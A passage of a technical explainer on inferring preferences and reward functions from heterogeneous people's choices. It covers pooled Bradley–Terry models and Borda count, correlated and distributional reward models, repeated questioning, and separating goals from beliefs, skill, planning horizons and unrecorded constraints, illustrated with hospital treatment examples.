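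The data alone cannot determine the split between task and strategy rewards, because adding any function to the task reward and subtracting it from every strategy reward leaves the totals unchanged. The method resolves this by penalising large strategy rewards, which moves as much as possible into the task reward. This is sensible if a common task exists. In the earlier treatment example, where Δ is 1 for type A and −4 for type B, the two groups want opposite things, but a squared penalty that counted both types equally would still give a "task" difference of −1.5, halfway between them.

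### When the same word has different meanings

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give several reasons to expect near-consensus on what values mean. In the 2025 paper, they argue that people have similar moral intuitions and that socialisation passes values on within a society. Both 2026 papers cite medicine as a field with largely agreed meanings, and the one on individual agents mentions autonomy and beneficence. They also argue that people's value systems cannot be compared without a common grounding, which is a reason to want consensus but not evidence that it exists. They acknowledge that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, and that a multicultural society may have no common grounding.

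None of their experiments with societies tests the assumption, because the researchers wrote the definitions for the train travellers and gave all the simulated people the same grounding. An invented medical case shows what can happen if the assumption is false. In it, doctors and patients both give survival and quality of life equal weight, but doctors use "quality of life" to mean relief from symptoms, and patients use it to mean time spent at home. The table shows how one treatment differs from its alternative in each of three choices, and how often each group would choose it under the Bradley–Terry model with both weights equal to 1.

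| Choice | Survival | Symptom relief | Time at home | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra drug instead of none | +1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Strong pain treatment instead of standard | 0 | +1 | +0.25 | 73% | 56% |
| Home care instead of hospital care | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 27% | 62% |

An analyst who adopts the doctors' meaning of quality of life and fits weights to the first two choices gets (0.5, 0.5) for doctors, which is correct, and (0.8, 0.2) for patients, who actually care about quality of life exactly as much as doctors do. The fitted model also predicts that 35% of patients would choose home care, when 62% would. Adding the third choice to the data makes the inference worse. The best-fitting weight on quality of life for patients becomes slightly negative, or almost zero if the method allows only positive weights. The analyst then concludes that patients don't value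 quality of life, even though it is the reason they choose home care.

Coherence may not reveal the problem. Doctors and patients agree about which treatment is better for quality of life in the first two choices, so coherence on those choices is 1. They disagree only on the third. If doctors and patients are equally numerous and everyone judges all three pairs, the coherence of "quality of life" is still 0.83. If only one person in ten is a patient, a grounding that follows the doctors has a coherence of 0.97, which looks like near-consensus.

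Low coherence also does not prove that people disagree. In the car problem, all the simulated people had the same idea of comfort, but SVSL-P reached a coherence of only 0.75 on that value because it had not learned that idea well.

The train data show how much the weights can depend on the definitions. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reanalysed the same travellers' choices with the definitions enforced less strictly, the weights for a single cluster changed from almost 100% on comfort to 15% on time, 35% on cost and 50% on comfort. The model then reproduced 90% of choices instead of 81%, but its coherence on time fell to 0.64. With three clusters, the time cluster disappeared, and time had no more than 12% of the weight in any cluster.

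An analyst who knows people's roles can guard against this by calculating coherence separately for doctors and for patients, using pairs, such as home care and hospital care, on which plausible meanings of a value conflict. If a grounding fits one group much worse than the other, each group needs its own grounding. The two sets of weights are then no longer directly comparable, but comparing the groundings still shows which treatments the groups judge differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings that vary between people to future work.

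## What pairwise comparisons reveal about disagreement

An analyst can calculate coherence separately for doctors and patients only if the data record who gave each answer. Many datasets of pairwise comparisons leave this out, or contain just one answer from each person. The analyst can infer only some features of the population's distribution of rewards from such data, however many people take part. Inferring the others requires asking different questions or going back to the same people.

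### Why a pooled reward function ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward function fitted to pooled answers ranks options by Borda count when the data leave out hidden context, such as who gave each answer.

Let p(a,c) be the share of answers that prefer option a to option c, with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model means choosing a score û for each option so that the answers are as probable as possible. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each score is zero:

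Σ_c [σ(û(a) − û(c)) − p(a,c)] = 0

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the sum runs over all the other options. So for every option, the model's predicted win rates add up to the same total as the observed ones. If a has a higher score than b, the model predicts that a beats b more than half the time and does better than b against every other option. So a's predicted total is higher, and its observed total must be higher too. The observed total is the Borda count, up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the order.

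Suppose that 60% of people rank three treatments X, Y, Z, that the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and that everyone answers comparisons according to their ranking. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average win rate is 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, so its average win rate is 70%. The fitted scores are about 0.3 for Y, 0 for X and −1.2 for Z. The pooled reward function therefore puts Y first, although 60% of people prefer X to Y. X would have come first if the analyst had left out Z, which nobody ranks first.

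The majority could also make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's average to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the system combines their answers have an incentive to lie like this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that designers who train a reward model may adopt this voting rule without intending to choose one.

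The Borda count depends on an option's position in each person's ranking, but not on how much the person likes it. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, each person always picks the option they prefer, so mild and strong preferences produce identical answers. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the problem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function and also follows the Borda count.

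### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of scores for each option. In one version the distribution is a Gaussian with mean μₐ and variance σₐ², and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Both choose the distributions that make the observed answers most probable.

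One test of the method used chatbot data that mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when they ranked answers by average score. When they instead used a very pessimistic score, the lowest 1% of each distribution, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. The whole improvement came from the spread of the distributions, which was wide for answers that were helpful but harmful. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

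The formula assumes that the scores of a and b are independent, and anonymous comparisons don't provide enough information to test this. If two options have the same mean score, the model predicts a 50:50 split regardless of their variances.

### Different populations with identical pairwise data

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In their model, which economists call a correlated probit model, each person's rewards for n options are a single draw from a multivariate Gaussian, and the person chooses the option with the highest reward. The covariances describe which options the same people tend to like.

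Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix the level and scale of the rewards by convention and prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many Gaussian populations still produce exactly the same results for every pair. This is because pairwise comparisons provide one number for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the model has n − 2 more unknowns than that. With three options, there are three numbers and four unknowns.

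The problem is easiest to see when all the mean rewards are zero, because every pair then splits 50:50, whatever the covariances. Suppose a hospital offers two similar drugs and an operation to one of two possible populations. In the first, people's rewards for the three treatments are unrelated. In the second, rewards for the two drugs have a correlation of 0.9, so people who like one drug usually like the other, and rewards for the operation are unrelated to both. All the rewards have the same variance.

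| Population | Result for any pair | Choose the operation out of all three | Choose each drug out of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards unrelated | 50:50 | 33% | 33% |
| Rewards for the two drugs correlated | 50:50 | 45% | 27.5% |

In the second population, the two drugs split the same supporters. The hospital couldn't tell the two populations apart from pairwise comparisons, however many people it asked, but one question about all three treatments would show the difference. A pooled Boltzmann model fitted to the pairs would predict a one-third share for each treatment in both populations.

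Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this works in general: choices of the best of three options identify the means and the covariances. The probability of each full ranking follows from

P(i > j > k) = P(j > k) − P(j is the best of the three)

because whenever j beats k, either i beats j or j is the best. For three options, these ranking probabilities determine the Gaussian up to its scale. For more options, the analyst solves every set of three and uses the pairs that different sets share to put them all on one scale.

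The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no method can avoid this growth. Their guarantee also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. There are six such rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee shows that the error shrinks as data accumulate, but this factor makes it too loose to use for planning a survey.

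In experiments, the researchers used a model to predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. On one simulated population with zero means and strong correlations, the model was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when trained on pairs.

The gains on real data were small. On a survey where everyone ranked the same set of sushi, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three data, 65% with pairs, and 66% for a pooled model that ignores correlations. On jokes and films, the best-of-three model did about as well as the pooled one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some options in these datasets are more popular than others, which is enough to predict most choices.

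Correlations mattered more when the researchers used the sushi models to choose a menu. The pooled model's best two-item menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model's was tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item that people who dislike tuna tend to like, so more people found their favourite on that menu.

### One choice among three from each person

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the linear rewards and Boltzmann choices that IRL usually assumes. If half of the population has weights w and the other half has weights −w, every pairwise comparison splits 50:50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

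For example, suppose half of a chatbot's users put a weight of +2 on answer length and half put a weight of −2. The chatbot offers answers with lengths 1, 0 and −1, measured from the average. If users choose among all three, 44% pick the longest, 44% the shortest and 12% the middle one. Users indifferent to length would pick each a third of the time. The middle answer's low share shows that users are split, even though each user chose only once.

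Fox and colleagues proved a general theorem that one choice per person can identify the distribution of weights. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem requires varied features, at least three options per choice, and a distribution of weights without very heavy tails. It also requires that the options people see not depend on their preferences. This last condition is doubtful for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, because people with different goals are likely to ask different things.

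Pairwise comparisons can also be enough if each person makes many different ones, because the analyst can then estimate each person's weights separately. However, the number of comparisons per person has to grow with the number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advice with three simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated user chose once between phrases that described a personality. An EM algorithm then sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices.

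| Data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models trained on known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering a third phrase improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it for the third. But the models trained on known types still did far better on both opposites. One choice among three may identify the distribution in principle, but an estimate from a real sample can still be poor.

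### Asking the same person again

None of this shows whether people's answers to a particular question reflect stable differences between them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study this without assuming any form for the reward function. In the treatment example, score an answer +1 for the aggressive treatment, −1 for the gentle one, and 0 if the person has no strict preference. Let m be the average answer that one person would give if the analyst could ask them again and again. Three numbers then describe the population:

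- the average direction μ, which is the mean of m over people
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m between people
- the non-binary share α, which is the probability that an answer is 0

Saravanan and colleagues assume that someone without a preference tosses a fair coin when the survey forces a choice. The share of answers for the aggressive treatment is then (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous answers therefore identify μ but not τ or α, which can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

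Three very different populations, for example, all choose the aggressive treatment half of the time:

| Population | Same answer when asked twice | Decline to choose if allowed | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Half always choose each treatment | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the noise for the first population, personalising for the second, and asking more questions or abstaining for the third. To tell the three apart, the analyst needs both repeated questions and an option to decline, because repeated questions alone cannot separate the first population from the third, and an option to decline alone cannot separate the first from the second.

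Repeats identify τ through a covariance. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two answers from the same person to the same question. If the answers are independent once we know the person, their product averages m² for that person. Averaging over everyone and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m:

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − (E[Y])²

In the treatment example, type A chooses the aggressive treatment 73.1% of the time, so m = 0.462. For type B, m = −0.964. Therefore

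μ = 0.7 × 0.462 − 0.3 × 0.964 = 0.034

E[Y₁Y₂] = 0.7 × 0.462² + 0.3 × 0.964² = 0.428

τ = 0.428 − 0.034² ≈ 0.43

If everyone chose the aggressive treatment 51.7% of the time, μ would still be 0.034, but τ would be 0. Rates of disagreement also give τ. In the mixed population, two different people disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 29% of the time. The first rate always exceeds the second by τ/2.

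*What Does Disagreement Mean?* is a workshop paper that tests the method only on synthetic data built from the constructions in its proofs. In those tests, repeats and an option to decline together reliably distinguished the three cases, but neither did so alone. The covariance formula doesn't depend on the tests, but it assumes that the two answers are independent. τ would be too large if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, and too small if they change their minds between the two questions.

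Persistent disagreement also measures only how stably people's answers differ, whatever the reason. Like the pooled reward, it barely reflects how strongly they feel. Even if Δ for type B were −40, τ would be only 0.45.

### How many repeats the average reward requires

The average reward depends on how strong each person's preference is, and under Boltzmann choice, repeated answers can reveal that strength. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* works out how many repeats are necessary. It assumes that rewards lie in a known range and that β is known and equal for everyone, but it makes no assumption about the number of types. Each sampled person compares the same pair of options d times on the same task.

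Suppose someone chooses the aggressive treatment W times out of d. With β = 1, the obvious estimate of their reward difference is ln(W/(d − W)), which is infinite if they give the same answer every time. The naive solution is to limit estimates to the known range. For a person whose true value is at the top of the range, this lowers overestimates to the true value but leaves underestimates unchanged, so the errors no longer cancel. The resulting bias can be as large as 1/√d, and sampling more people doesn't reduce it. To rank options whose average rewards differ by ε, the naive method therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε² repeats per person.

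A better method replaces each logarithm with a harmonic number, Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H₀ = 0. The estimate becomes H_W − H_{d−W}, which is always finite. If p is the person's probability of choosing the aggressive treatment, the expected estimate is the sum of the first d terms of the series

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k

The left side is the true reward difference, so the bias is the sum of the missing terms, which shrinks exponentially as d grows. The better method needs on the order of log(1/ε) repeats, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate. If the gap between two options halves, the naive method may need four times as many repeats, while the better method needs only a fixed number of extra repeats.

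The fixed number can be large, however. Applied to the treatment example, the better method would give these estimates on average:

| Answers per person | Type A | Type B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.96 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −1.45 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.93 | −2.18 | −0.003 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −2.74 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −3.25 | −0.27 |
| True value | 1 | −4 | −0.5 |

With one answer per person, the estimate is μ, which favours the wrong treatment. From the fifth answer, the estimate ranks the treatments correctly, but the margin is so small that only an enormous sample would reveal it. The estimate for type B improves slowly because strong preferences are hard to measure from choices. Three answers per person were enough in principle for an analyst who knew there were only two types, but this method doesn't use that knowledge and needs more answers.

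A randomised version needs fewer answers per person on average. The number of answers used from each person is chosen at random, and the later terms of the series, which few people reach, get more weight. The average then stays constant however small the gap is, but a few people still have to answer many times.

Existing datasets fall far short of this. The paper cites January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' responses. The dataset contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 votes each. Even that average overstates the number of useful votes per person, because the method requires the same person to vote repeatedly on the same task and the same pair of chatbots.

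The time people take to answer may substitute for multiple comparisons from each person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses it as additional evidence about preferences when every comparison comes from a new person. This would suit a website with many occasional visitors, though response times also depend on how fast people read.

### What to ask, of whom and how often

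For a fixed number of answers, asking each person twice makes the estimate of μ somewhat less precise but makes it possible to estimate τ. Suppose a hospital can collect 2,000 answers about the two treatments. Asking 2,000 people once would give μ a standard error of 0.022 and provide no information about τ. Asking 1,000 people twice would raise the standard error of μ only to 0.027, and would also estimate τ with a standard error of 0.029. The true τ is 0.43, so even asking 100 people twice would be enough to show that the disagreement is real. The hospital should leave some time between the two questions and mix them with others, so that people are less likely to remember their first answer.

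The hospital should also record who is answering. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve what a system learns. With the earlier mix of types among doctors and patients, one answer from each person would show that 66% of doctors and 37% of patients choose the aggressive treatment. The difference between roles accounts for only 0.08 of the persistent disagreement of 0.43, so the hospital would still need repeated answers to measure the rest.

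At least part of the survey should let people say that they have no preference. If there are more than two treatments, some questions should ask for the best of three. The hospital should assign questions at random, because doctors who choose which cases to judge may choose the ones they feel strongly about. Asking each person several different questions shows which preferences go together. Low-rank models such as Fan and colleagues' rely on this information.

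The hospital probably cannot ask everyone the same question ten or twenty times to find the average reward, but it could ask people to rate each treatment on a numerical scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to such ratings by least squares recovers the average reward even when the context is hidden. This result assumes that people report their rewards accurately and on the same scale, but a patient's rating of 7 may not mean the same as a doctor's.

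## Telling different goals from different knowledge, skill and constraints

Repeated questions can show that two people reliably choose differently, but not that they want different things. Suppose two doctors treat similar patients with high blood pressure. The first, from the opening example, has weights (5, −1) and prescribes the strong dose at 69% of visits. The second prescribes it at 40%. Any one of the differences in this table would explain the gap.

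| What differs | The second doctor | Strong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Values a normal month at 1.67 instead of 5 | 40% |
| Planning horizon | Has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9 | 40% |
| Belief | Thinks the strong dose works with probability 0.63 instead of 0.9 | 40% |
| Information | Sees a kidney test, missing from the record, that rules out the strong dose for 42% of patients | 40% |
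| Constraint | Has 42% of patients whose insurer refuses to pay for the strong dose | 40% |

Ordinary IRL treats the discount factor, the odds of success and the available options as known, so it would infer a different goal in all five cases. The hospital needs to tell these cases apart because it could correct a mistaken belief about the drug, but overruling a doctor who has seen a kidney test could hurt patients.

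### Intensity and consistency

The table leaves out differences in consistency. A less consistent doctor, with a lower β, chooses more randomly, which moves the rate towards 50% but never past it. Consistency therefore cannot explain why the second doctor usually avoids the strong dose, but it can make a preference look stronger or weaker than it is.

As with a single expert, choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in reward. Suppose one patient's reward for the gentle treatment is 4 higher than for the aggressive one, and their β is 1. For a second patient, the gentle treatment's reward is only 1 higher, but their β is 4. Both patients pick the gentle treatment 98% of the time, so asking them to make the same choice again can't tell them apart.

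Comparing people's trade-offs is safer than comparing the sizes of their weights, because changing β multiplies all of a person's weights by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. If one patient has weights of −4 on side effects and −2 on cost, and another has −1 and −0.5, both would accept two extra units of cost to avoid one unit of side effects. An analyst who fixes β at 1 for everyone can therefore check whether the inferred weights differ in ratio or only in size. Doctors with weights of (2.5, −0.5), (5, −1) and (10, −2) may differ only in how consistently they choose, whereas weights of (5, −1) and (5, −3) imply different trade-offs.

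To compare strengths, the analyst needs a common unit. For example, the hospital could ask everyone to choose between two identical treatments, one of which costs £10 more. People who often pick the more expensive one would get a low β. But this assumes that £10 matters equally to everyone, which is unlikely if some patients are much richer than others.

### Planning horizon

With a discount factor of 0.3, the difference in value between the two doses is −1 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 5 = −0.4, which gives the second doctor's rate of 40%. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for both doctors concludes that the second doctor values a normal month a third as much as the first does.

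In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) infer one reward function for all the experts and a separate discount factor for each. Their example is intensive care units, where teams differ in how soon they take patients off a ventilator. They interpret the faster teams as putting more weight on immediate changes in the patient's condition.

Yao and colleagues search for the experts' unknown discount factors in two layers. The outer search tries a discount factor for each expert, and the inner calculation looks for a single reward function that makes every expert's policy optimal. If there is none, at least one of those discount factors must be wrong. More experts make wrong combinations easier to reject, because each expert adds one equation for every state and action but only one new unknown for every state. Simply adding unknown discount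 factors to an existing method doesn't work, because it may give several experts the same discount factor even though their policies differ, and the maximum-likelihood solution may not reproduce the experts' behaviour.

In three small simulated tasks with three experts each, a grid search found a reward function that fitted all three experts only when it used their true discount factors. With two experts in one of these tasks, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted perfectly, and about 40% of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. These calculations used the experts' exact policies. In the same task, one of the two algorithms, designed for experts who always take the best action, estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but were not the true values.

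The method relies on the shared reward function, and Yao and colleagues leave the case where rewards and horizons both vary to future work. In the blood-pressure example, if each doctor may also have her own weight on normal pressure, one can infer only the product of that weight and the discount factor from the records. A drug that takes two months to work would help separate the two, because a short-sighted doctor discounts its benefit twice. If both doctors give side effects a weight of −1, the short-sighted doctor would prescribe this drug at 31% of visits, while a doctor who instead cares less about blood pressure would prescribe it at 39%.

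### Skill

People may also share a goal and differ in how well they pursue it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) assume that the analyst can rank people by skill. They point out that an expert's record omits the mistakes the expert avoids. If a good doctor always chooses treatment X, the analyst cannot tell from her record whether treatment Y is slightly worse or deadly. They prove that a reward function can make the expert's behaviour optimal and still give the same value to two non-experts, even when one does far worse than the other.

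Their method looks for weights that give higher-ranked people more total reward, with the widest possible gaps between ranks. They tested it on a 16 × 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, although the expert's route did not show this. With examples from four ranks, the method recovered the preference for even rows, and its policies did at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

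Castro and colleagues also applied the method to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, ranking them by how much of the day they spent without a passenger. This assumes that all the drivers have the same goal, so a driver who waits near home because she wants to finish early would count as unskilled.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do without a ranking. They assume that a share αᵢ of demonstrator i's decisions comes from an optimal policy, and the rest from a suboptimal one. Both policies are the same for everyone, and only the shares differ. Starting from random shares, the algorithm repeats two steps:

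1. Train a classifier to guess who made each decision, and use the current shares to convert its guesses into the probability that the decision came from the optimal policy.
2. Set each αᵢ to the proportion of demonstrator i's decisions for which this probability exceeds one half.

A decision that is common among skilled demonstrators and rare among unskilled ones is probably a good one. But the data alone don't determine which of the two policies is good. If two demonstrators follow one policy for 90% and 50% of their decisions, swapping the policies' names changes those shares to 10% and 50%, which fit the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about a few decisions, and report that one can be enough. In benchmark control tasks, their method beat existing ones even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's decisions were optimal. It performed comparably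 to methods trained only on the optimal decisions.

The same model fits people with different goals. In the earlier treatment example, type A makes up 90% of doctors and 50% of patients. An analyst who treated each role as a single demonstrator could describe doctors as 90% skilled and patients as 50% skilled. If the expert who names the good policy is a type A doctor, the analyst will count the goals of patients who aren't type A as mistakes.

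The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires less detail about how people go wrong. The analyst specifies only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward, and the method keeps every reward function that satisfies all the limits.

Suppose the rewards for the aggressive and gentle treatments are non-negative and add up to 1, and let Δ be the aggressive treatment's reward minus the gentle treatment's. One doctor chooses the aggressive treatment 90% of the time, and we assume she loses at most 0.05 per decision on average compared with always choosing the better treatment. If the aggressive treatment is better, she loses 0.1Δ, so Δ is at most 0.5. If it is worse, she loses −0.9Δ, so Δ is at least −0.056. A second doctor chooses it 40% of the time, and we assume she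 loses at most 0.12, so Δ is between −0.3 and 0.2 by the same reasoning. Together, the two records limit Δ to between −0.056 and 0.2. The second doctor's record lowers the upper limit even though we allow her larger losses.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. If the demonstrators' behaviour covers enough of the possibilities and their limits are close to their true losses, the set can contain only reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if nobody demonstrated anything close to that policy. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while their own method's error can be made as small as desired. Their experiments on grid worlds and language model fine-tuning were consistent with the theory.

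This method, too, gives misleading results if the demonstrators have different goals. Suppose two doctors never make mistakes, but one always wants the aggressive treatment and the other always wants the gentle one. With both limits at zero, the only remaining possibility is Δ = 0, which describes neither doctor. The analyst gets no warning, because equal rewards for every option satisfy any limits, so the set is never empty.

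### Missing information and constraints

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A when blood pressure is low and treatment B when it is high. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset omits the measurement. Under conventional IRL, B would appear better and the doctors would appear to choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The doctors could equally be right and the record incomplete. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are close to optimal and estimate how much information must be missing for this to be true.

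Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded decisions and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each trajectory, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, choosing the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. Each adjustment is a sum of local bumps, so it can change the reward for certain measurements without affecting the others. The average size of the adjustments is the measure of missing information, but the method doesn't recover the missing measurements.

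In simulated navigation, the size was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined one decision, 1.1 when one fact determined two decisions, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two decisions. Benac and colleagues then hid some of the information in a cancer simulator and in real intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure.

| Information available to the method | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size |
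|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one weak predictor | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measures | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: everything recorded | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments are more informative than the gains in accuracy, because the method fits each adjustment to the same actions used to measure accuracy. In the intensive care data, adding weak predictors barely changed the size, and adding the rest of the record cut it by more than half, as expected if the size measures relevant missing information.

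But an adjustment that applies to one trajectory has the same mathematical form as a personal reward function. The 5.63 that remains with the full record could reflect unrecorded bedside observations or differences in clinicians' priorities. Benac and colleagues attribute it to missing information because they assume a shared reward function. Assigning patients to doctors at random would help separate the two explanations. Unrecorded facts about patients would then average out across doctors, and any large remaining difference in prescribing would come from the doctors themselves.

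Unrecorded constraints cause the same problem as unrecorded measurements. If an insurer refuses the strong dose for 42% of the first doctor's patients, her rate of prescribing it drops from 69% to 40%. If the record includes the refusals, the analyst can remove the strong dose from the options at those visits. Her rate at the remaining visits is still 69%, and the refusals no longer change the inferred weights.

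### Goals cannot be inferred from behaviour alone

All of these methods need assumptions that don't come from the records, such as a shared reward function, limits on people's losses or an expert's judgement. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper models a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An analyst sees only the resulting policy.

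For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So even if an analyst knew what a doctor would do in every situation, this would not rule out any reward function. If a doctor always prescribes the strong dose, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- She wants her patients to be well and chooses sensibly.
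- She wants them to be ill and always chooses the worst action for her own goal.
- She wants nothing and prescribes the strong dose out of habit.
- She wants only to prescribe strong doses.

Choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a doctor who wants patients to be well from one who wants them to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program can be used to compute the doctor's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into the "habit" explanation, so the habit explanation is never much longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few extra instructions.

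These results assume a reasonable programming language, since the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is much longer than the simplest one. It has to specify the size of every bias and, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

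Observing the doctor in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed explanation fits in all of them. The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. Weights of (5, −1) with β = 1 predict the same choices as weights of (−5, 1) with β = −1. Analysts exclude the second by assuming that β is positive, which few people would dispute but no record of choices could justify.

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that, given a few assumptions about planners and rewards, data can determine the rest. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. But these assumptions can vary between groups. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. An analyst comparing doctors with patients should therefore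 check whether both groups agree on what counts as a mistake.

Other kinds of data can help if the analyst accepts some assumptions. For example, the hospital could tell the second doctor that the strong dose works with probability 0.9. If she then prescribes it at 69% of visits, a mistaken belief is the most plausible explanation for her earlier choices. This inference assumes she believes the figure and acts on it.

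### When several experts help

If everyone has the same goal, differences in their circumstances make it easier to identify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that an analyst can check. For an expert who follows the soft Boltzmann rule with policy π, the reward function has the form

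r(s,a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

where λ is 1/β, T contains the transition probabilities, and v(s) is the expert's total expected value from state s. With one expert, every choice of v gives a valid reward function, which is the ambiguity described at the start. With two experts who share a reward function, the right-hand sides must be equal, so the unknown reward drops out. This leaves one linear equation for each state and action, and the only unknowns are the two experts' values in each state. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is identifiable, up to an added constant, exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

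The blood-pressure example has two states, so the rank must be 3. It is 3 if the strong dose works with probability 0.9 in one clinic and 0.8 in the other. Suppose doctors with the same goal prescribe the strong dose at 69% of visits in the first clinic and 59% in the second. Converting these rates to differences in value gives

w₂ + 0.36w₁ = 0.80

w₂ + 0.27w₁ = 0.35

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₁ = 5, so w₂ = −1. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if their discount factors differ and the analyst knows both.

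No number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including people's actions. A doctor may be happier in summer than in winter, but nothing she prescribes changes the season, so her choices can't reveal this preference. In a simulated model of company investment, where productivity varied in this way, the rank was 552 and identification required a rank of 799. Restricting the reward to three known features made it identifiable. Sometimes the analyst can predict good behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward function. Four experts were enough for this in a simulated grid with changing winds.

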